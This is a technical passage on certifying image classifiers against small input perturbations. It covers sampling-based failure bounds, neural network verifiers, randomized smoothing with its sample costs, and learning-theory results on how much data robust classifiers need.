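The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network, because the argument uses only two numbers per input. With $\eta=10^{-4}$ and $\alpha=0.005$, the formula gives 989,534 images. The zero-failure rule would need about 53,000 for a single pair chosen in advance, so covering every pair at once takes about 19 times as many.

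The guaranteed limit on fragile inputs is higher than $\eta=10^{-4}$. If the sample contains no counterexample for a given $r$ and $\kappa$, the share of inputs with a distance below $r$, among those with confidence of at least $\kappa$, is less than $\eta/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of inputs that must reach confidence $\kappa$ for the guarantee to apply. Blohm and colleagues set $p_{\min}$ to 1%, so nearly a million images give a limit of 1%. With a slower checker, they used 31,635 images, $\eta=0.0025$ and $p_{\min}=5\%$, for a limit of 5%. The overall confidence is 99% in both cases, because a separate step, which checks how common each level of prediction confidence is, adds another 0.005 to the probability of error.

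The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the checker. The larger sample used an attack, which can miss a closer misclassified input, so the result bounds how often that attack succeeds within $r$. The smaller sample used a verifier that may understate the safe distance but never overstates it. The verifier supports a stronger claim about each input but takes longer to run, about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters. The attack took from under a minute for a small MNIST network to about five hours for an adversarially trained network with 9.5 million parameters.

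In 230 trials on 40 networks, the guarantee appeared to hold on separate test images 211 times. Blohm and colleagues trace many of the 19 exceptions to particular splits of the data. Excluding those splits, they count 5 failures in 180 trials, or 2.8%, compared with an intended rate of 1%.

The sampling may account for some of the excess. The theorem requires independent draws from the population, but a million new images weren't available. Blohm and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to a held-out fifth of the training data (12,000 images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10), so each image yielded roughly 80 to 100 samples. Noisy copies of these images can't reveal the network's failures on images outside the held-out set.

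Blohm and colleagues also prove a version for this situation. It uses the total variation distance $\Lambda$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations assign to any one event. If the sampled population is at a distance $\Lambda$ from the real one, the limit rises from $\eta/p_{\min}$ to

$$\frac{\eta+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With $\eta=10^{-4}$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. A distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

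## Certifying a prediction against every small perturbation

A worst-case certificate is a proof that a network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. Random sampling can't supply such a proof because it can miss perturbations that cause errors. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole set of allowed perturbations. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If the bound is positive for every rival, no perturbation in the set causes an error.

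Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier can certify. It is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Bounds on a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the correct class always scores 2.5 and the only other class scores $h_1+h_2$, so the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. The original input is $(0,0)$, where the margin is 2.5, and each coordinate may change by up to 1.

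Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Both inputs lie in $[-1,1]$, so $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie in $[-2,2]$, and both hidden neurons lie in $[0,2]$. The margin is at least $2.5-2-2=-1.5$. This bound is negative, so the method can't certify the input.

The network is in fact robust. The neuron $h_1$ equals 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ equals 2 only when $x_2 = -1$, so they can't both equal 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron. The sum of the two neurons is $2x_1$ when both are active, which is at most 2, and it is also at most 2 when only one is active. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 0.5.

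Linear bounds keep some of the connection. On $[-2,2]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $z/2+1$. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$h_1+h_2\ \le\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\ =\ x_1+2\ \le\ 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the bound on the margin improves to $-0.5$. It is still too low, because the straight line lies above the ReLU function everywhere except at the two ends. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so these errors build up.

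Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1+x_2\le 0$, then $h_1=0$ and the margin is at least 0.5. If $x_1+x_2\ge 0$ and $x_1-x_2\le 0$, then $h_2=0$ and the margin is again at least 0.5. If $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are both positive, the rival's score is exactly $2x_1$, and the margin is still at least 0.5. These three cases cover every permitted input, so the certificate is complete.

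### Why exact verification is hard

The two neurons above needed three cases, but $k$ neurons that can each be active or inactive can produce up to $2^k$ cases, and a verifier can't always avoid checking most of them. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly.

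The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem known as 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form like "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. For each variable, compute

$$x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),$$

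which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. For the clause above, compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_a-(1-x_b)-x_c\big).$$

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The margin is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. If a tie counts as an error, the network is robust only when no such assignment exists. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, even though the network has just one hidden layer.

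This argument concerns the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. An annual competition, most recently held in Lisbon, tests verifiers on shared problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. That year's main problems included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A secondary track had a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. Another set of problems used two classifiers built as vision transformers, the architecture behind many current image models, each with at most 76,000 parameters.

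### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations found by an attack, doesn't make the network easy to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network classified 41.99% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but the verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. So the network's adversarial accuracy could be close to 42% or far lower.

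Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Interval bounds work better for this than the more accurate linear ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds, which makes the loss easier to minimise. Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so recent methods combine them with a loss on attacked images and use branch and bound for the final certification.

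Melis and colleagues also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the resulting network has an accuracy of 36.69% under attack and a certified accuracy of 35.84%, so its adversarial accuracy on the test images is known to within one percentage point. But its clean accuracy is 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the adversarially trained network.

Another approach is to limit how fast the network's output can change. If the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, an input with margin $m$ is safe within a radius of $m/K$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once a bound on this constant is known, certifying an input takes only one run of the network.

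Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is $2\times 2=4$. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. The product then stays at 1 at any depth. This design let them train certifiable networks with up to 2 billion parameters, when most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

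Their certificates measure perturbations by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For the networks of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues, the limit applies to each value separately. The two kinds of figure are not comparable, because an $\ell_2$ change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each by only 0.65/255.

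| Dataset | Permitted perturbation | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 7 layers, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 7 layers, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per value | 7 layers, Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64×64 pixels | 1/255 per value | 7 layers, De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |
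| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ norm 36/255 | 512 million parameters, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ norm 108/255 | 512 million parameters, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ norm 36/255 | 2 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ norm 1.0 | 2 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version with 200. For the CIFAR-10 results in the table, Hu and colleagues added artificially generated images to the training data. Without those images, a network with 256 million parameters reached 73.2% at 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

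### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals by certifying a different classifier built from it. Given a base network $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If $f$ returns the label $A$ for at least a fraction $p>1/2$ of the noise, then $g$ returns $A$ for every input within an $\ell_2$ distance of

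$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this theorem. It requires nothing of $f$, which can have any architecture and any size. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64 for $p=0.9$ and 1.16 for $p=0.99$.

The proof bounds the effect of an attacker moving the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $\delta$. The original and shifted clouds overlap, so a label that is very common in one can't be rare in the other. Among all $f$ that return $A$ on a fraction $p$ of the original cloud, the worst case is the one that returns $A$ least often on the shifted cloud.

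That $f$ should return $A$ where the original cloud is dense compared with the shifted one. The ratio of the shifted density to the original one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(x'-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far the point $x'$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with $A$ on the near side. For the near side to contain a fraction $p$ of the original cloud, the boundary has to be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so the probability of $A$ falls to

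$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and $A$ then remains the most common label. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, an attack of size 0.5 can lower the probability of $A$ to 91% and one of size 1.0 can lower it to 63%, but neither changes $g$'s prediction.

The radius can't be increased without more information about $f$, because $f$ could be the network with the flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change any predictions, and $R$ is the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary.

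### Predicting, certifying and abstaining

No one can compute the probabilities in $g$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling, using separate procedures for prediction and certification.

To predict, the program runs $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of the input and counts the labels. It returns the most common label if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise it abstains. The lead is significant if a fair coin would split the two labels' combined count at least this unevenly with probability at most $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha=0.001$ and all 100 runs return one of two labels, the program returns the more common label only if it appears at least 67 times.

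To certify, the program takes these steps:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate $A$.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns $A$.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound $p$ on the probability of $A$, at confidence $1-\alpha$.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return $A$ and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

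Step 2 needs a new sample because a label may be the most common in a small sample partly by luck, and reusing the same draws would count that luck as evidence. Cohen and colleagues also considered Webb and colleagues' splitting method, but didn't use it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee of this kind.

The probability $\alpha$ concerns only the program's own random draws, and is the chance that they are unrepresentative enough to make $p$ too high. If $p$ is a true lower bound, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including the one an attacker with full knowledge of the network would choose. Quantile accuracy, by contrast, allows a fraction of perturbations to be harmful.

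At $\alpha=0.001$, up to one image in a thousand may still receive a false certificate. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that a smaller $\alpha$ requires many more samples. The second objection is weak, because lowering $\alpha$ from $0.001$ to $0.000001$ only doubles the number of samples needed for the same best-case radius.

The certificate also applies to the ideal classifier $g$, not to the output of the prediction program that users receive. Just inside the certified radius, the probability of $A$ may be barely above one half, so an attacker can make the program abstain most of the time. The program may also return a wrong label there, with probability at most $\alpha$ per query.

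### What the samples cost

Even if $f$ returns $A$ for every possible input, a finite sample can't establish that $p$ is 1. When all $n$ draws agree, the lower bound is

$$p=\alpha^{1/n},$$

so the largest radius that a program can certify is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives this limit at $\alpha=0.001$. The times assume the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, 110 seconds for 100,000 draws on a 2018 graphics card.

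| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound $p$ | Largest radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 18 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Certifying a small radius takes far fewer samples, and prediction takes even less computation. With 100 samples, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% at 10,000 samples.

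### What the noise costs in accuracy

The radius is proportional to $\sigma$, so adding noise can certify larger perturbations, but it also hides the object in the picture. Cohen and colleagues train $f$ on noisy images because a network trained without them may classify them poorly. Even with this training, accuracy falls as $\sigma$ rises. Their best ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5 used $\sigma=0.25$ and had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 1.0, with $\sigma=0.5$, these fell to 37% and 57%, and at a radius of 3.0, with $\sigma=1$, to 12% and 44%.

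The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2.0 with $\sigma=0.5$, but 100,000 draws at that noise level can't certify a radius above 1.91. The 19% presumably comes from the network with $\sigma=1$.

Better training has since reduced the loss. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists certified accuracy of 45% at a radius of 1.0 and 28% at 2.0 for a 2020 ImageNet classifier that combines smoothing with adversarial training. Other researchers remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying the image. The diffusion model can estimate the amount of noise incorrectly, and the classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle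 such images and raises certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

Smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At a radius of 0.14 (almost exactly 36/255), *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.08% certified accuracy for a smoothed network run 2,000 times per image. The Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues reaches 41.2%, but with a single run and no sampling error. The paper also proposes a one-run substitute for the smoothing certificate, but its guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

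### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Fixing the number of draws in advance wastes computation when the only question is whether an image is robust at a given radius. With $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 0.5 requires $p$ to exceed $\Phi(1)=0.841$. If $f$ returns the candidate label for only half of the first few hundred draws, the other 99,000 are unnecessary. But an ordinary confidence bound isn't valid if the program checks the results after each draw and stops once they look decisive.

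*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this problem with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every draw, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all of these intervals contain the true value. The program can therefore stop at any time.

One construction computes an ordinary interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on, and divides the permitted error $\alpha$ among these intervals. The $k$-th interval gets $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the sampling continues.

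A second construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value $p$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next run of $f$ will return $A$. A correct bet on $A$ pays $1/p$ times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays $1/(1-p)$ times the stake. If $p$ is the true probability, the game is fair and no strategy has an expected profit. Before draw $t$, the gambler estimates the probability of $A$ as $\hat q_t$ from the earlier draws and splits the money accordingly. With $x_t=1$ when $f$ returns $A$ and 0 otherwise, the money after $n$ draws is

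$$W_n(p)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\hat q_t}{p}\right)^{x_t}\left(\frac{1-\hat q_t}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_t}.$$

In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha=0.001$, the program can therefore discard any $p$ for which the gambler's money reaches 1,000 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

Voráček tested the method on CIFAR-10 against an earlier adaptive procedure, which tries a few preset sample sizes in turn. At a radius of 0.5, the betting method took an average of 531 draws to decide whether an image was certifiable, compared with 1,976 for the earlier procedure. At a radius of 2.0, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. Both methods averaged far fewer draws than the usual fixed sample of 100,000.

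These savings come from images that are clearly above or below the threshold. They don't remove the limits in the table, so certifying a radius of 3.8σ still takes about 100,000 draws, even if the classifier gives the same label on every one. Measuring $p$ also still takes many draws. On CIFAR-10, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000 on average.

Voráček also tightens the Clopper-Pearson bound itself, which is slightly looser than necessary because counts are whole numbers. Drawing one extra random number to interpolate between neighbouring counts gives the exact confidence level. The improvement is largest when nearly all draws agree, which is when the standard bound limits the certified radius.

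Later work has mostly tried to get more information from each run. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to the network's continuous scores, whereas the standard method uses only the winning label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that takes the Lipschitz constant into account. Knowing this constant rules out the abrupt flat boundary in the original proof, which allows a larger radius.

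*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies images nearly ten times faster by passing the noise through a locally linear version of the network. *RRISE* (2026) describes two more ways to reduce the number of draws, by using fewer on easy images and by reusing results from related networks. Even with these savings, it describes smoothing as hard to deploy where answers must come quickly.

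### Certificates compared with failure probabilities

A worst-case certificate implies a failure probability of zero for every noise distribution that stays inside the perturbation set. Unlike a guarantee that the failure probability is small, it requires no knowledge of how the noise arises, and it ensures that an attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts or from studying the network.

Deterministic certificates depend on the verifier being free of bugs. The 2025 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. A certificate doesn't show that the predicted label is correct.

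A failure probability can be informative even when no certificate is available. The adversarially trained network that α,β-CROWN couldn't certify might still fail on only a tiny fraction of perturbations, and an evaluator could establish this in minutes by sampling. Sampling also works for any disturbance that a program can simulate, such as fog or a dirty lens, and doesn't require a mathematical description of the set of possible images.

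Failure probabilities can also cover much larger disturbances than certificates can. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a full-size ImageNet picture of 150,528 values has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 194. At that noise level, smoothing with 100,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 1.91, so the certificate doesn't cover the noise used to compute it.

If smoothing with noise of $\sigma=0.5$ gives a lower bound of $p=0.99$ for an image, the base network $f$ returns a label other than $A$ with probability at most 1% under that noise, and $g$ returns $A$ under every perturbation smaller than 1.16. Both guarantees come from the same noise samples and hold at the same confidence level. The first applies to $f$ under one assumed kind of noise, while the second applies to $g$, which is slower to run, under any sufficiently small change.

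## Mathematical results on the data and accuracy that robustness costs

Sampling and certification assess a trained network. Learning theory, the mathematics of what can be inferred from a limited sample, covers how many training examples it takes to obtain a robust classifier and how accurate that classifier can be. Most results favour the probabilistic requirement over the worst-case one, but some concern artificial examples, and others depend heavily on what is held fixed.

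### Measuring how easily a class of networks overfits

A network usually does better on its training data than on new data, because training partly fits patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. This difference is called the generalization gap. One way to bound it is to measure how well the available classifiers can fit random labels.

Take $N$ training inputs and flip a fair coin for each, with $s_i=+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Find the function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ whose outputs agree best with the coins, and average that agreement over all possible flips. The result is the Rademacher complexity of the class:

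$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F})=\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,f(x_i)\Big].$$

For functions that output $+1$ or $-1$, the complexity is 0 for a class with a single function, because that function matches half of the coins on average, and 1 for a class that can reproduce every pattern of coins.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the training sample, every classifier in the class satisfies

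$$\text{risk}-\text{training risk}\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\text{losses})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}},$$

where the complexity is that of the losses the classifiers produce. The bound holds for all classifiers at once, so it covers whichever one the training selects. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.018, so nearly everything depends on the complexity. Once that reaches 0.5, the bound says nothing. For deep networks it often says nothing, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, acknowledge, although versions that take the network's margins into account do better.

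### Random noise and worst-case changes

Noise accuracy fits straight into this theorem. It is ordinary accuracy on the population of perturbed inputs, so if each training image gets one random perturbation, the perturbed images are independent draws from that population and the theorem applies as it stands. With $C$ perturbations per image the draws are no longer independent. Wang, Webb and Rainforth deal with this by treating all the perturbed copies of one image as a single data point, and prove that the gap for the statistically robust risk is at most

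$$2K\,\overline{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal{F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

Here $K$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the network's output, and $\overline{\mathrm{Rad}}$ is the average complexity over the $C$ perturbed copies of the training set. The last term contains $N$ rather than $NC$, so making more perturbed copies of the same images doesn't shrink it.

The analysis uses an earlier bound on the complexity of the network itself. This bound grows with the logarithm of $d_{\max}$, the number of nodes in the widest layer. A full-size ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but if the input is the widest layer, moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet raises the logarithmic factor by only about 1.4.

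Under worst-case perturbations the picture looks different. Yin and colleagues consider an attacker who can change each of $d$ input values by up to $\epsilon$, and prove a lower bound on the complexity of the resulting worst-case margins:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{adv}})\ \ge\ k\,r\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_F}{N}+\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is an upper limit on how much the layers together can stretch an input, $\lVert X\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared values in the training data, and $k$ is a constant. The factor $\sqrt d$ is 7 times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10.

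Wang, Webb and Rainforth take the contrast between $\log d$ and $\sqrt d$ as a reason to expect smaller gaps under noise. They also give the main caveat, which is that the theorem only uses complexity to set an upper limit on the gap, and a high limit doesn't prove that the gap is large. Yin and colleagues point out that complexity does determine, up to constant factors, the largest gap of any classifier in the class. But training may never select that classifier. Measured gaps on CIFAR-10 are much larger under attack, as the theory suggests, though complexity may not be the reason.

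### How much of the difference comes from the attacker

The two growth rates are not fully comparable, because the bounds make different assumptions. The logarithmic bound also assumes a limit on the sum of the lengths of each layer's rows of weights. A layer that copies its $d$ inputs doesn't stretch them, but its rows have a total length of $d$. For a network with such layers, the bound grows faster than $d$ rather than logarithmically. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues doesn't assume this limit, so it applies to a larger class of networks.

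Both bounds also depend on the magnitude of the data. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, then $\lVert X\rVert_F/N$ equals $0.5\sqrt{d/N}$, which grows as $\sqrt d$ even without an attacker. With $\epsilon=8/255$, the attacker's term is about 6% as large.

Yin and colleagues' comparison is fairer for linear classifiers, because they put the same limit on the weights in both settings. As with the linear bounds in *PROVEN*, an attacker can lower the correct class's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, while random changes mostly cancel out.

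If the weights satisfy $\lVert w\rVert_p\le W$, the attacker adds at most

$$\epsilon\,W\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt N}$$

to the complexity, and the adversarial complexity is never below either the ordinary one or a fixed fraction of this term. For $p=2$ the term grows as $\sqrt d$. For $p=1$ the dimension drops out, which is why Yin and colleagues suggest penalising the sum of absolute weights in training. But with $p=2$ and pixel values around 0.5, the ordinary complexity is already so large that the attacker raises it by less than 10%. The attacker's term dominates only if the data are small compared with $\epsilon$. For ordinary images, then, these bounds don't explain a large gap under attack.

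### A model in which robustness provably needs more data

A stronger argument is based directly on the number of examples needed, without complexity bounds. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes in $d$ dimensions with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$. Each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

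One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy in this model. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal $\theta$ plus an error of size $\sigma$ in each coordinate. On a new input the errors mostly cancel, so the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of around $d$.

An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling by changing every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors alone contribute about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d$ to this reduction, which exceeds $d$ once $\epsilon\sigma$ is above 1.25. Averaging $N$ examples divides the errors by $\sqrt N$, so $N$ has to grow in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, and therefore to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

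Schmidt and colleagues prove that this number of examples suffices for 99% robust accuracy when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected error under attack is at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, about the same as always giving the same answer. Random noise of the same size adds at most 0.02 to a variance $\sigma^2$ that grows as $\sqrt d$, so one example still gives almost the same accuracy.

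The proof of the lower bound needs only one perturbation per class, which the attacker can choose without seeing the classifier. The result therefore also covers distribution shifts that move all inputs of a class by the same small amount.

However, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, and one example again suffices for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers need roughly $\epsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

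### When a class of classifiers is easy or impossible to learn

Quantile accuracy is harder to analyse than noise accuracy because each input either passes or fails. Robey and colleagues prove that it can need far less data than adversarial accuracy. For any threshold $\rho_0$ between 0 and 1/2, they construct a class of classifiers for which the number of training examples required is

$$\Theta(1)\ \text{ if }\ \rho_0\le\rho\le 1-\rho_0,\qquad \Theta\big(\log_2(1/\rho_0)\big)\ \text{ if }\ \rho=0.$$

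Here $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors", with the error and confidence held fixed. Ordinary learning of this class also requires the first figure.

The construction starts from $m$ inputs with separate perturbation sets, where $m$ is about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)+1$. For every subset of these inputs, the class contains a classifier that makes errors only in a tiny region near each input in the subset. These regions are too small to count when $\rho\ge\rho_0$, but they do count at $\rho=0$, so there the class can produce all $2^m$ patterns of passes and failures, and the learner needs about $m$ examples.

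This proves that such a class exists, but the result doesn't extend to neural networks trained on photographs. The saving is also modest at realistic tolerances, with $m=21$ for $\rho_0=10^{-6}$. And at $\rho\ge\rho_0$ every classifier in the class has the same quantile accuracy, so the only task left is to estimate that accuracy.

A different construction gives the opposite result. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, study proper learning, in which the learner must return a member of the class it started with, as when training a network with a fixed architecture. They measure the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, any class with a finite VC dimension is properly learnable from a finite sample.

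For quantile accuracy, this is false at every tolerance $\rho$ below 1. For any sample size, Raman and colleagues construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which every proper learner can fail. For each learner, there is a population on which one member of the class has a quantile accuracy of 100%, yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns a member with a quantile accuracy below 87.5%. The perturbations are ordinary uniform noise in a ball. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved the corresponding result for worst-case robustness in 2019.

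The construction places classifiers exactly at the threshold. Near each of several inputs, every classifier errs on a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations, the most that is allowed. Near some of these inputs, it also errs on a small additional set of perturbations, which puts it over the limit. These additional sets are so small and so well separated that the class looks simple by ordinary measures, but they determine which inputs pass.

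Removing the sharp threshold removes the problem. Suppose the loss rises gradually with the failure probability $P$ of an input, for example as $\min(P/\rho,1)$. Raman and colleagues prove that choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data then works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every perturbation distribution. The sufficient sample size is of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot K^2\ln(K/\gamma)+\ln(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^2},$$

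where $\gamma$ is the permitted excess loss and $K$ is again the steepness of the loss, which is $1/(2\rho)$ in this example. Noise accuracy corresponds to the loss $P$ itself, with $K=1/2$, so its sample size is close to that of ordinary learning. This is firmer support for the claim that noise accuracy is cheap in data than the network bounds are, because it holds for any class and needs no limits on weights.

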